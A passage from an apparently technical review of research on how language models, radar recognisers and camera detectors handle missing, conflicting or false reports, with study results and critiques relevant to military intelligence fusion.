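Li and colleagues also read the plans to see how they went wrong. When more than 40% of the sentences were missing, models tended to base their plans on whatever simple quantity was left. For example, if the deletions removed the terrain and the nearby civilians but left the troop numbers, a model would often just compare the numbers. It didn't become more cautious or ask for clarification. When reports conflicted, models tended to pick one version, apparently arbitrarily, and plan as if the conflict didn't exist. The paper doesn't count how often either behaviour occurred, so it is evidence that they happen but not of how common they are.

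### How much of the loss comes from false content

The false reports replaced true ones, which would hurt any planner, so Claude's loss of 0.36 does not by itself show that it handles contradictions badly. Suppose the N'Djamena scenario mentions the position of the rebels' heavy weapons only once, and the damaged version puts them in a different building. A human officer who read only the damaged version would also attack the wrong building. A reader can detect a false report only if something left in the text conflicts with it, as when a report of twelve tanks appears beside an inventory that lists shells for only four.

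Deleting 40% of the sentences lowered Claude's score by 0.10, so about 0.10 of the 0.36 loss might be due to the missing true facts. The other 0.26 would then be the extra harm from replacing them with false ones. Some of that harm was unavoidable, because even a careful reader couldn't have spotted the falsehood. The rest was a failure of reasoning, because the model didn't account for a visible conflict. The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm was of each kind.

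Even as a measure of the extra harm, 0.26 is approximate, because Li and colleagues deleted sentences but replaced data points, and a sentence can contain several data points or none. One line of the N'Djamena scenario gives the ammunition for the tanks, the machine guns and the infantry, while others only describe the fighters' temperament. Deleting one sentence may also leave an important fact in place if the scenario states it twice. Deleting 40% of the sentences and replacing 40% of the data points may therefore have damaged quite different amounts of useful information.

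Li and colleagues also criticise the models for not being cautious, but their marking scheme may not reward caution. It has no points for asking for confirmation or for planning around both versions of a disputed fact. A planner who sent scouts to find out which building held the weapons might lose points for timing and gain none for caution.

No human officers planned from the damaged scenarios, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.48 is poor or about what a competent staff would achieve with the same reports. Kott and Milks recommended comparing fusion systems with humans in this way. A clearer test of contradiction would keep the true report and add the false one beside it, so that a careful reader could always see the conflict. It would also give officers and models the same pages.

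The judges are a smaller concern. All three were also among the nine models tested, so they may have favoured their own plans. This would distort a model's losses only if the favouritism varied with the damage, because constant favouritism would raise the model's scores equally in every condition. Li and colleagues compared the judges with human experts only on whether plans in 27 scenarios were lawful, and the two agreed 85 to 93% of the time. That agreement is little evidence of how well the judges mark timing or the allocation of forces.

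Two further measurements would have made the results more useful. Li and colleagues call the plans "confidently flawed", but they didn't ask the models how confident they were, so the phrase describes only the plans' tone. They also found that step-by-step reasoning raised decision quality by 0.01 to 0.03 in the five models that offer it, but they reported this comparison only for complete scenarios. Reasoning might help more when reports conflict, since a model that lists the facts before it plans is more likely to notice that two of them disagree. Or it might only produce a longer justification for whichever version the model picked first.

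Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores are probably out of date. The ranking of which problems reduced accuracy most may hold for longer, because believing a false fact harms any planner more than lacking a true one. A stronger model would avoid that extra harm only where the text gave it some way to detect the falsehood.

### Judging a war from the news

For WARBENCH, researchers damaged tidy scenarios by a fixed percentage, but Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, used news articles that were already messy. They followed the war between Iran, the United States and Israel from 27 February to 6 March 2026 and chose 11 moments, such as the first strikes and the damage to the Natanz nuclear site. For each moment, they gave five models articles from 12 outlets and tried to include only those published by then. The pool grew from 158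 articles to 1,787, and the researchers dropped the oldest when the text became too long. They left in repeated stories and conflicting reports. The models answered 42 questions, such as whether Iran would retaliate, and gave a probability with each answer.

The score for each question is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The average was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for a forecaster who always answers 50%. Li, Li and Zhou call this score "calibration consistency", but it doesn't measure calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, and seven of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but scores only 0.58. Claiming to be certain of all ten would have scored 0.70. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, 0.63, and may simply have been more cautious than the other models. Li, Li and Zhou warn that bold answers can inflate the score.

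The models did best on economic questions (0.79) and worst on questions about the widening of the war and about political signals (0.67 each). On average, they gave the actual outcome a probability of 91% on whether energy importers would look for other suppliers, but only 18% on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. The researchers conclude that models reason more reliably about economic consequences than about ambiguous intentions. Another explanation is that the economic questions were easier, since almost anyone would expect importers to look elsewhere when a major gas producer shuts down. Having human forecasters answer the same questions could have shown which explanation is right, but the study did not do this.

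At the first moment, on the eve of the war, the articles described a huge American military build-up but also reported progress in talks with Iran. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4 gave a 75% chance to American strikes and a 60% chance to Washington putting sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. Gemini 3.1 Flash gave 75% and 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 90% and 36%, which are more consistent with each other. The questions had no deadline, so talks could have come first and strikes later, but that is a generous reading because both answers were about the same week. The researchers asked the models each question separately, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini seem to have leaned towards the evidence most related to each question. An officer who asked only one of the two questions would not have seen the tension between the answers.

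Later news may also have got into the articles, possibly because news sites update articles without changing the original date. When asked about the situation on 28 February, before Iran had struck back, Claude named Iran's new supreme leader, whose appointment the study dates to 3 March. It also mentioned Iranian missile strikes on American bases, although the question was whether Iran would retaliate. The other four models received the same text, but their answers implied that the American and Israeli strikes had not yet happened. If the text did contain later news, these models either missed it or gave more weight to the many older articles. Some of the scores may therefore come from answers already in the text and not from forecasting.

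Li, Li and Zhou present their work mainly as a record of how models reason. It is less useful as a measure of lost accuracy, because they had no cleaner or fuller set of articles to compare with. The average score fell from 0.71 at the first moment to 0.61 at the last, when the models had far more news, but the questions had also changed, so the drop doesn't show that more news made the models worse.

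### Radar recognisers in unfamiliar conditions

Many reports that reach a planner start as images, and the programs that label them can lose much more accuracy than the planning models did. Researchers have studied this loss closely in synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radar echoes and works at night and in any weather. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides target recognition into detection, which finds places that may contain a target, and classification, which names the target. Most of the figures below measure classification on images that all contain a vehicle, so they leave out the false alarms that a recogniser would produce over an empty field.

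For more than 25 years, the main test for programs that identify vehicles in radar images has been MSTAR, which covers ten military vehicles. Recent programs are right about 99% of the time on it. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a harder set of drone radar images, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. It trained ten recognisers and then changed one condition at a time. The middle column shows ConvNeXt, a standard image-recognition network. Random guessing among the 40 types would be right 2.5% of the time.

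| What differed between training and testing | ConvNeXt | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Radar looked down at 30° instead of 15° | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Radar looked down at 45° instead of 15° | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| Radar looked down at 60° instead of 15° | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Radar saw other sides of the vehicle | 21.1% | 29.0% |
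| City, factory and woodland instead of open ground | 16.5% | 33.6% |

Changes to the radar itself reduced accuracy fairly little, while changes to the viewpoint or the surroundings eliminated most of it. Having fewer training images can't be the main reason, although the recognisers did have fewer in the harder tests than in the first one. ConvNeXt scored 88.4% on the frequency-band test, which used about 28,000 training images, and 16.5% on the terrain test, which used about 20,000.

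Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, looked for the cause by blanking out parts of the images. With a square covering the vehicle in every training and test image, a version of ConvNeXt still identified the vehicle correctly 63.3% of the time on the newer set and 73.3% on MSTAR, which it could do only by learning which backgrounds went with which vehicles. In new terrain, the background reduced its accuracy, which was 22.8% with whole images and 30.8% with images showing only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings. A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

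The background is only part of the problem. Even when the network was given only the square containing the vehicle, its accuracy dropped from 94.7% in the terrain it had trained on to 30.8% elsewhere. The square was larger than most of the vehicles, so some misleading background may have remained inside it. Vehicles also look different on radar in new places. In *ATRNet-STAR*'s images, buildings and trees cast radar shadows over some vehicles and add their own echoes to others. A recogniser that has learned to identify launchers in open fields may therefore fail to identify one beside a barn, even if it has learned nothing misleading from the fields themselves.

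Shaya also measured the effect of viewing angle while keeping the number of training images the same. When all the training images came from one angle, accuracy at that angle was 83 to 89%. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the images over more angles didn't help, because each angle then had fewer.

The most worrying result for military use is that training a network on images of some vehicles from a given angle can make it worse at recognising other vehicles from that angle. An intelligence service could face this problem if it had images of most vehicles from every angle but had seen a new launcher only from a low angle. Shaya simulated this by removing 10 of the 40 vehicle types from the training images at one angle. With a 45° gap, the network named those 10 correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle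 had training images at that angle. In 89.5% of cases, it gave them the name of one of the 30 vehicles it had been trained on at that angle. It seems to have learned that an image from that angle must show one of those 30.

An operator might not notice the errors, because the network named the 30 familiar vehicles correctly 68.6% of the time at the same angle. Shaya calls the errors confident but gives no confidence scores, and the network had to choose one of 40 names. A system that could answer "unknown" might have caught some of them. Shaya proposes a check that doesn't depend on the network's confidence. Software can compare the known angle of each image with that of the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle, and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

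### Weather and disagreeing sensors

Cameras work poorly in some weather that radar can penetrate. *AegisBench* (2026) tests programs that detect people in aerial search-and-rescue images, with effects such as rain, dust and darkness at several levels of severity. The detector YOLOv11 found 89.1% of the people in clear images and 85.5% in rain at level 3, but none in low light at level 3. An average score for "robustness to weather" can therefore hide a condition in which the detector is useless. The severity scales differ between conditions, so these results don't prove that darkness is generally worse than rain.

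Glare from water was the only condition that also added many false alarms. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, went from 33 false alarms to 655, and the share of its detections that were real people fell from 96.7% to 51.3%. These figures imply that its correct detections fell from about 970 to about 690. An analyst would have had to check nearly as many false alarms as real people.

Fog tends to make a detector report fewer objects. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested a program that detects drones. As the fog thickened, the program missed more drones, and from about the fourth fog level none of its correct detections had a high confidence score. The boxes it still drew around drones were about as well placed as before. A version trained with fog kept many high scores at every level, though its share of false detections also rose with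 the fog. If a system uses the version trained without fog and shows only detections above a fixed high score, its operator will see no detections in thick fog. An empty display is then only weak evidence that there are no drones, because the detector would probably have missed them anyway.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines lowering the required score in bad weather and accepting more false alarms. Choosing the right score requires realistic test images, which are scarce. One widely used set of real fog scenes has only 101. Researchers therefore often use artificial weather, which may not match real weather. *ATRNet-STAR* reports a similar mismatch in radar, where earlier studies imitated hidden vehicles by blanking out patches, although real obstructions look different.

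A second sensor can help if the weather affects it less. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compared a camera system with radar systems on road scenes in fog and light snow, which were absent from the training data. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The camera system scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, with hallucination rates above 90%. The radar systems stayed above 0.44 in every condition. In fog, the camera system described things that weren't there, rather than failing to report objects as the drone detector did. A fusion program would therefore receive camera reports that contradicted the radar.

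The study tested the two sensors separately, so it doesn't show how a fusion program would handle the conflict, but the likelihood ratios used earlier can illustrate the problem. Suppose a camera and a radar are each right 80% of the time in clear weather, and a village is as likely to hold a launcher as not. In fog, the camera is right only half the time, while the radar is unaffected. The camera reports a launcher and the radar reports none. A program that still uses the clear-weather figures will treat the reports as cancelling out and give a probability of 50%. The correct answer is 20%, because the camera's report now carries no information. The program needs an estimate of each sensor's reliability in that day's weather, and 101 foggy images are a small sample for making one.

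## Experiments on how language models weigh conflicting sources

According to the theory, a language model weighing conflicting reports should consider first how often each source has been right, then whether the reports come from separate observations, and only then how many reports there are, since copies add nothing. In WARBENCH, models seemed to choose between conflicting reports arbitrarily. More controlled experiments, mostly on civilian questions, have found regular patterns in what models believe, but some of these patterns come from features that should carry no weight, such as how many times a text is repeated on the page.

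### Rejecting an unreliable source

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models avoid sources that any careful reader would distrust. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven sources, ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy texts. Each document carried its supposed web address. Since the subjects were invented, a model could find the answers only in the documents.

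In the first task, a model received one untrustworthy document among 15 irrelevant ones, and a question that only the untrustworthy one answered. The right response was "I don't know". The second task added a reliable document with a slightly different answer. For example, a Britannica-style article gave an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, and a fan-fiction story gave it as $9.5 billion. In the third task, the model had to summarise a subject from a reliable and an unreliable document and leave out anything that appeared only in the unreliable one. The instructions always told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. These are the error rates when the unreliable source was 4chan and the reliable one, where there was one, was Britannica:

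| Model | 4chan alone | 4chan contradicts Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

The model o3 almost always preferred Britannica's figure to 4chan's, but it also repeated 4chan's figure almost every time it was the only one available. Choosing between two sources only requires ranking them, whereas with a single source the model has to judge whether that source is good enough to use. A text whose author doesn't care whether it is true has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should leave the reader about as uncertain as before. A military system could face the same problem if cloud or jamming blocked its better reports and left only a dubious one.

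Models that reasoned step by step before answering handled contradictions better. Larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family. Reasoning didn't always help. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but then named a grant programme from the fan fiction in its summary.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired real Reuters articles with articles on the same topics from unreliable sites, and inserted a contradictory detail such as the colour of a politician's shirt. This task counts "I don't know" as an error, along with any answer that gives both versions, though a commander might prefer either to a confident choice. GPT-4o's error rate was 29%, compared with an average of 20% on the invented documents. Gemini's was 24%, but it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, so it can rarely have given the wrong detail.

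### Labels and track records

A model may judge a source's reliability by what kind of source it is. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) isolated this effect in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They created 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organisations. The two tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's profession. They first asked each model about the detail without naming any sources. Then they attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the model's probability for each answer changed.

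All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked "No source available". Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked highest overall. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. These preferences may be sensible on average, but source labels are easy to fake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weigh evidence differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing in the text confirms that source.

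A source's track record is a better guide. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios set in places such as warehouses, hotels and laboratories. In one test, two observers disagreed about a fact. The first had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the second in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else the same.

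Being right four times out of eight is no better than a coin flip when there are two versions to choose from. A reader who cares about reliability should therefore believe the observer with the better record, and switch sides whenever the researchers swap the records. If a reader did this in every scenario, swapping the records would change the share of choices for one version by 100 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues don't mark either choice as correct, since the better observer could still be wrong this time, but the records are the only difference between the observers that gives a reason to prefer one.

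On the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by the full 100 points, Grok 4.3's by 73, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33, GPT-5.4's by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B's by 0. Yet when asked directly which observer had the better record, all five models answered correctly at least 98% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B could identify the better observer but did not use that information when deciding which one to believe. Testing only whether a model can identify reliable sources, for instance by asking it to grade them, would therefore have missed the problem.

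A full 100 points doesn't prove that GPT-6 Sol weighs records correctly, because a model that treated the better observer as infallible would make the same choices. Telling the two apart would require asking the model for probabilities. A record of seven correct reports out of eight justifies at most moderate confidence, partly because eight reports is a small sample.

The order of the reports also affected some models, though it should make no difference when the events have fixed times. Qwen3.5-27B tended to believe whichever report came last on the page, an effect of 44 points. GPT-6 Sol showed almost no order effect and responded strongly to when the event happened.

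Some of these weaknesses are easy to reduce. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, including each observer's record, the effect of swapping records rose from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Arranging the same facts as a ledger made no clear difference, but adding a rule on how to weigh evidence raised the effect to 64 points. In Qwen3.6-27B, the effect reached 65 points in the same way. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it stayed below 1 point whatever the researchers added, so a staff would have to check whether the remedy works on its own model.

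### The appearance of rigour

Sources often explain how they reached their conclusions, and a good method is a legitimate reason to give a report more weight. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models check that the numbers make sense. The study used workplace conversations in which four sources give different estimates of a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. One source, an analyst, either gives only a number or describes a method, with or without statistics. Each of six models then had to give a single estimate.

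To measure how much a model relies on the analyst, Pradhan and Goley use the Source Preference Index:

SPI = (model's estimate − mean of the others) / (analyst's value − mean of the others)

Suppose the other three sources average 40, the analyst says 100, and the model answers 70. The SPI is 30/60 = 0.5. An SPI of 0 means the model gave the other sources' average, and an SPI of 1 means it adopted the analyst's number. A plain average of all four sources would be 55, for an SPI of 0.25.

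In the retention conversation, the analyst has data on 2,400 accounts and estimates retention at 75%. In the valid version, the 95% confidence interval runs from 72 to 78%. In the impossible version, it runs from 74.97 to 75.03%, but an interval that narrow would require about 8 million accounts. Pradhan and Goley also tried several ways of prompting the models to be more careful, including a checklist that named the exact statistical flaws to look for. The table gives the average SPI over all three subjects when the analyst disagreed with everyone else. The scores in the checklist columns are the original scores plus the reported changes.

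| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

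Without the checklist, Opus gave the analyst about twice as much weight as the other three sources combined, whether or not the statistics were possible. On average, impossible statistics gave the analyst about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did. When Pradhan and Goley asked which source was most credible, without asking for an estimate, models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76 to 100% of the time, compared with 7 to 36% for a bare number. The analyst's influence therefore did not come only from models shifting their estimates towards a precise figure.

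Pradhan and Goley argue that models can detect such flaws but don't use this ability when several sources are present. The evidence differs between the three subjects. In the advertising conversation, models seldom found the flaw even when they reviewed the analyst's claim by itself, so most lacked the ability to begin with. In the retention conversation, nearly all of them found it, but some also discounted the statistics when other sources were present. The analyst accounted for 60% of the sources' total influence on Opus with impossible statistics, 72% with valid ones and 60% with none. Opus was therefore right not to give the analyst more weight for the impossible statistics. The results for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 were similar.

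The disease conversation provides the clearest support. Its impossible statistic was a correlation of 0.97 between sewage samples and clinical cases, higher than the accuracy of either measurement allows. Opus identified the flaw 96% of the time when it reviewed the claim alone. But in the group conversation, the impossible correlation made the analyst more persuasive, with an 84% share of influence compared with 75% when the correlation was valid.

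Models often endorsed the analyst even after pointing out a flaw during the conversation. In the retention conversation, five models with visible reasoning questioned the impossible interval in 12 to 29% of cases, but still endorsed the analyst in about half to three-quarters of those cases. Sonnet, for example, called the interval suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced general scepticism, because every model that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging, since the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 0.10 to 0.28, with little loss of trust in valid statistics. But the checklist raised the weight that Qwen and OLMo gave to impossible statistics. It also named the flaws in advance,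 which a staff couldn't normally do. A simple instruction to think critically had no useful effect on any model.

Agreement among the sources also matters, but SPI measures it poorly because when another source agrees with the analyst, the mean of the others moves towards the analyst's value and SPI's denominator shrinks. Pradhan and Goley therefore compare SPI only between conversations with the same amount of agreement. They also studied agreement by corrupting and restoring the model's internal representation of the analyst's description of the method. In Qwen 32B, that description strongly affected the estimate when the analyst was alone and had almost no effect when a majority agreed, so an appearance of rigour helps a source most when no other source supports it. Nobody had refined the claims in these experiments by trial and error to persuade a model, as an adversary could.

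### Copies and corroboration

Schuster and colleagues tested whether models mistake copies for corroboration. They set one table from a government agency against social media users, the sources that models had trusted least. They presented the social media version in three ways and measured how far the models' preference moved, averaged over all 13:

- one user's table, shown twice: 30.0 percentage points
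- two users' identical tables, shown separately: 33.9 points
- one table, attributed to both users: 6.2 points

Under the theory, a table repeated by one user should get no extra weight, and two users should get the same weight whether their names appear above one table or two. The models instead responded mainly to how many times the text appeared. Repetition was enough to make all 13 models prefer the social media version to the government's. An instruction to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original preference.

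Schuster and colleagues also retrained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the retraining cut the effect of repetition by 78 to 79%. It largely preserved the model's other preferences, so it would also preserve a misplaced trust in official sources.

*What Counts as Evidence?* reported quite different results. It separated the effect of repetition from the effect of independent evidence in three steps. First, the same messenger repeated a report. Next, a second messenger passed on the same observation. Finally, the second messenger passed on a separate observation that supported the same version. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the rate at which models chose that version.

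| Model | Repeated report | Second messenger | Separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

Here, separate observations had a much larger effect than repetition in most models. Claude Opus 4.7 was still swayed by copies. A repeated report and a second messenger together added 27 points, as much as a separate observation did. GPT-6 Sol apparently became less likely to believe a report when it was repeated, which the theory doesn't justify either unless repetition is a sign of deceit.

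The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues used mostly newer models, and their scenarios stated which messages came from the same observation. Schuster and colleagues repeated whole tables and recorded the probability of each answer without letting the models reason first. Newer models may be better at discounting copies, or they may do so only when the text identifies which reports are copies, information that news reports and intelligence summaries often omit.

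Models that weigh sources' reliability well don't necessarily weigh their independence well, or vice versa. GPT-5.4 nearly ignored the observers' records but responded most to separate observations. GPT-6 Sol followed the records completely. When Zhang and colleagues varied records and independence in the same test, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than 1 point. The test may have missed some of the effect of independence, because if the record already settles which version to believe, an independent report can raise a model's confidence without changing its choice.

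Telling a model to count each source only once can create the opposite error, too little confidence in real corroboration. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) tested such an instruction using 2,976 cases in which two sources each provided three reports. In 744 of these cases, the reports from one source had independent errors, so all three deserved weight. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol appear to have followed the instruction anyway. In all 744, each gave almost exactly the probability that follows from using only the first report from each source. The model needs information about whether the reports share errors, which a source's name doesn't provide.

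### Reporting the conflict

A model that weighs its sources well may still leave their disagreement out of its summary. Many models also seem to answer even when their sources conflict. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models questions with two conflicting tables, no named sources and the added option "Can't be answered". Nothing favoured either table, but eight of the models gave that option a probability below 10%.

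*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect disagreement between sources that a written answer fails to acknowledge. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and compares each claim with each source document, labelling the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first score is the share of claims in conflict. The second is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged across all claims. If three reports support "there is a launcher beside the barn" and one contradicts it, the share for that claim is 0.25.

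Lower scores are better. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so a qualified claim such as "most reports place a launcher beside the barn, but one says the yard was empty" can avoid being counted as a conflict. The method correctly determined whether documents conflicted about a claim in 93% of 2,293 test cases. It missed about 10% of the conflicts and seldom reported one that wasn't there. The researchers checked 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the test's labels.

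Three models then wrote short reports from documents that disagreed about contested subjects. About half the claims in the reports were in conflict. Asking for caution and balance barely helped. Detailed instructions on acknowledging disagreement lowered the share of conflicting claims from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4-Mini and raised it from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B. Part of this result may come from how conflicts were counted. If a report says that one source claims X and another claims Y, the method can split the sentence into two claims and count both as conflicts, although a reader would see the disagreement at once. Intelligence summaries may well use sentences of this kind.

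Showing a model the conflicts can improve its answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the open model gpt-oss-20b answered 82.60% of questions correctly with documents from a web search. Accuracy rose to 83.87% with an instruction to consider the evidence carefully, and to 85.03% when the model was shown the detected conflicts and answered again. When a model first rated the documents' trustworthiness, accuracy rose only to 85.19%, about one more correct answer per 600 questions. This was a preliminary test of one model, so it can't show that reliability matters little. A model may also rate the documents correctly and then ignore the ratings, as models did in the other experiments.

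On questions with detected conflicts, the conflict signal also turned between 1.6 and 3.9% of the right answers into wrong ones, depending on the model. In one case, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. After seeing the conflicts, it changed its answer because several documents that seemed authoritative contradicted it. *ConflictScore* treats all documents as equally reliable and doesn't check whether some are copies, so it can show that documents disagree but not which side has the better evidence.

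### From factual questions to intelligence reports

Some of these experiments apply less well to war than others. *The SMeL Test* and *Whose Facts Win?* rely on kinds of sources that appear often in models' training data. In war, a source may be a villager on the telephone or a radio operator whose messages an army intercepts. Neither has a public reputation, and a government agency may belong to the enemy. A model that favors official documents over private individuals could then rank an enemy ministry's claim above the report of the only eyewitness. In *The SMeL Test*, the reliable source was also right by design. An intelligence officer can't ignore every dubious source, because one of them may have the only true report.

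The effects of repetition and order, and the failure to use track records, are more likely to carry over. They appeared in tests with invented people and places, so they don't depend on what a model knows about real ones. *What Counts as Evidence?* comes closest to intelligence work, because its observers are strangers whom the model can judge only by their records. But it gives each observer a record of eight verified reports and states where every message came from. Intelligence staff often have neither, so a model that does well in this experiment could do worse in the field.

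Another limitation of questions with publicly known answers is that some of the gain on TruthfulQA may have come from models relying more on what they had learned in training when they were shown a conflict. Training can't tell a model whether a launcher is beside a particular barn today. Relying on it may even do harm, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already considered likely. A test that inserts random false values can miss this effect, so a military test would have to include false reports that fit what the model already expects, such as a report of a launcher in the kind of place where launchers usually are.

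## Experiments on whether confidence falls when accuracy does

A system that makes more mistakes when it receives worse reports can still be useful if its stated confidence also falls. WARBENCH doesn't show whether this happens, because Li and colleagues didn't ask the models how confident they were. The experiments that have measured confidence mostly use language models and civilian questions. In some, confidence stays high when documents conflict, while in others a single piece of contrary advice lowers it far too much.

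### Stated confidence when documents conflict

In *NOVA*, Liu and colleagues put questions from four public sets to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the first test, a search program retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each question, and the model gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of asking, two of which made the model reason in steps. With all three, every model's expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the four sets, was above 0.4. ECE was lowest on StrategyQA (0.17 to 0.27), perhaps because its questions are yes-or-no, so a guess is right half the time. On Bamboogle, where the model has to combine several facts, it was 0.57 to 0.76.

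Retrieved passages can be good or bad, so this test doesn't show what caused the errors. For a controlled test, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write passages of known kinds. They gave two of the models a correct passage, either alone or with two others that contradicted it, were merely on the same topic, or were irrelevant. They also gave one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the added passages without the correct one. These are Llama's results, averaged over the four question sets and, where there was a correct passage among others, over its position:

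| Passages given to Llama 3.1 8B | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Correct passage and two related ones | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Correct passage and two irrelevant ones | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Correct passage and two contradictory ones | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Only related passages | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Only irrelevant passages | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Only false passages | 0.78 | 0.42 |

The second model, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason, did almost the same with contradictory passages. Its ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.49, and its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.49. With these passages, neither model's confidence was better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On StrategyQA, Llama's confidence was worse than chance, as a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one about two-thirds of the time.

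Liu and colleagues report that contradiction raised ECE on two of the question sets by 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for the DeepSeek version. These must be percentage points, because in the detailed results Llama's ECE on those two sets rose from about 0.11 to about 0.45. A relative increase of 31.6% would have taken it only to 0.14.

Average confidence stayed about the same when Liu and colleagues added the contradictory passages, so the rise in ECE came from lower accuracy. They don't chart accuracy for this test, but if Llama was overconfident at every level of confidence once the passages conflicted, its accuracy on those two sets must have fallen by at least 34 percentage points. Some loss was unavoidable, since two of the three passages were false. Given three passages with different answers and no other knowledge, a reader who trusted them equally would be right a third of the time, but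 would also state a confidence of about 33%.

The last three rows of the table show the effects of missing and false reports separately. Without the correct passage or any false ones, Llama was less well calibrated than before, but its confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With only false passages, its ECE was 0.78. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been at least 78%, and nearly all its answers may have been wrong. In WARBENCH, false facts likewise reduced plan quality more than missing facts did.

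Related and irrelevant passages affected calibration less than contradictory ones did, but they raised both models' average confidence. An irrelevant passage has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change confidence at all. If a military system had the same fault, fifty irrelevant pages about the harvest could make it more confident that there was a launcher beside a barn. The effect on ECE is less certain than that of contradictory passages, because the DeepSeek version's ECE rose by only 0.01 to 0.02 and the margin of error on a single question set is at least 0.03.

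These models were small and answered short questions about facts that were often in their training data. Image recognisers may behave differently, since one of the drone detectors described earlier lost its high confidence scores as the fog thickened.

### When contradiction gets too much weight

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found what looks like the opposite fault. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then told each model that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100%, had answered the same question. They invented this adviser and had it agree with the model's first answer, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".

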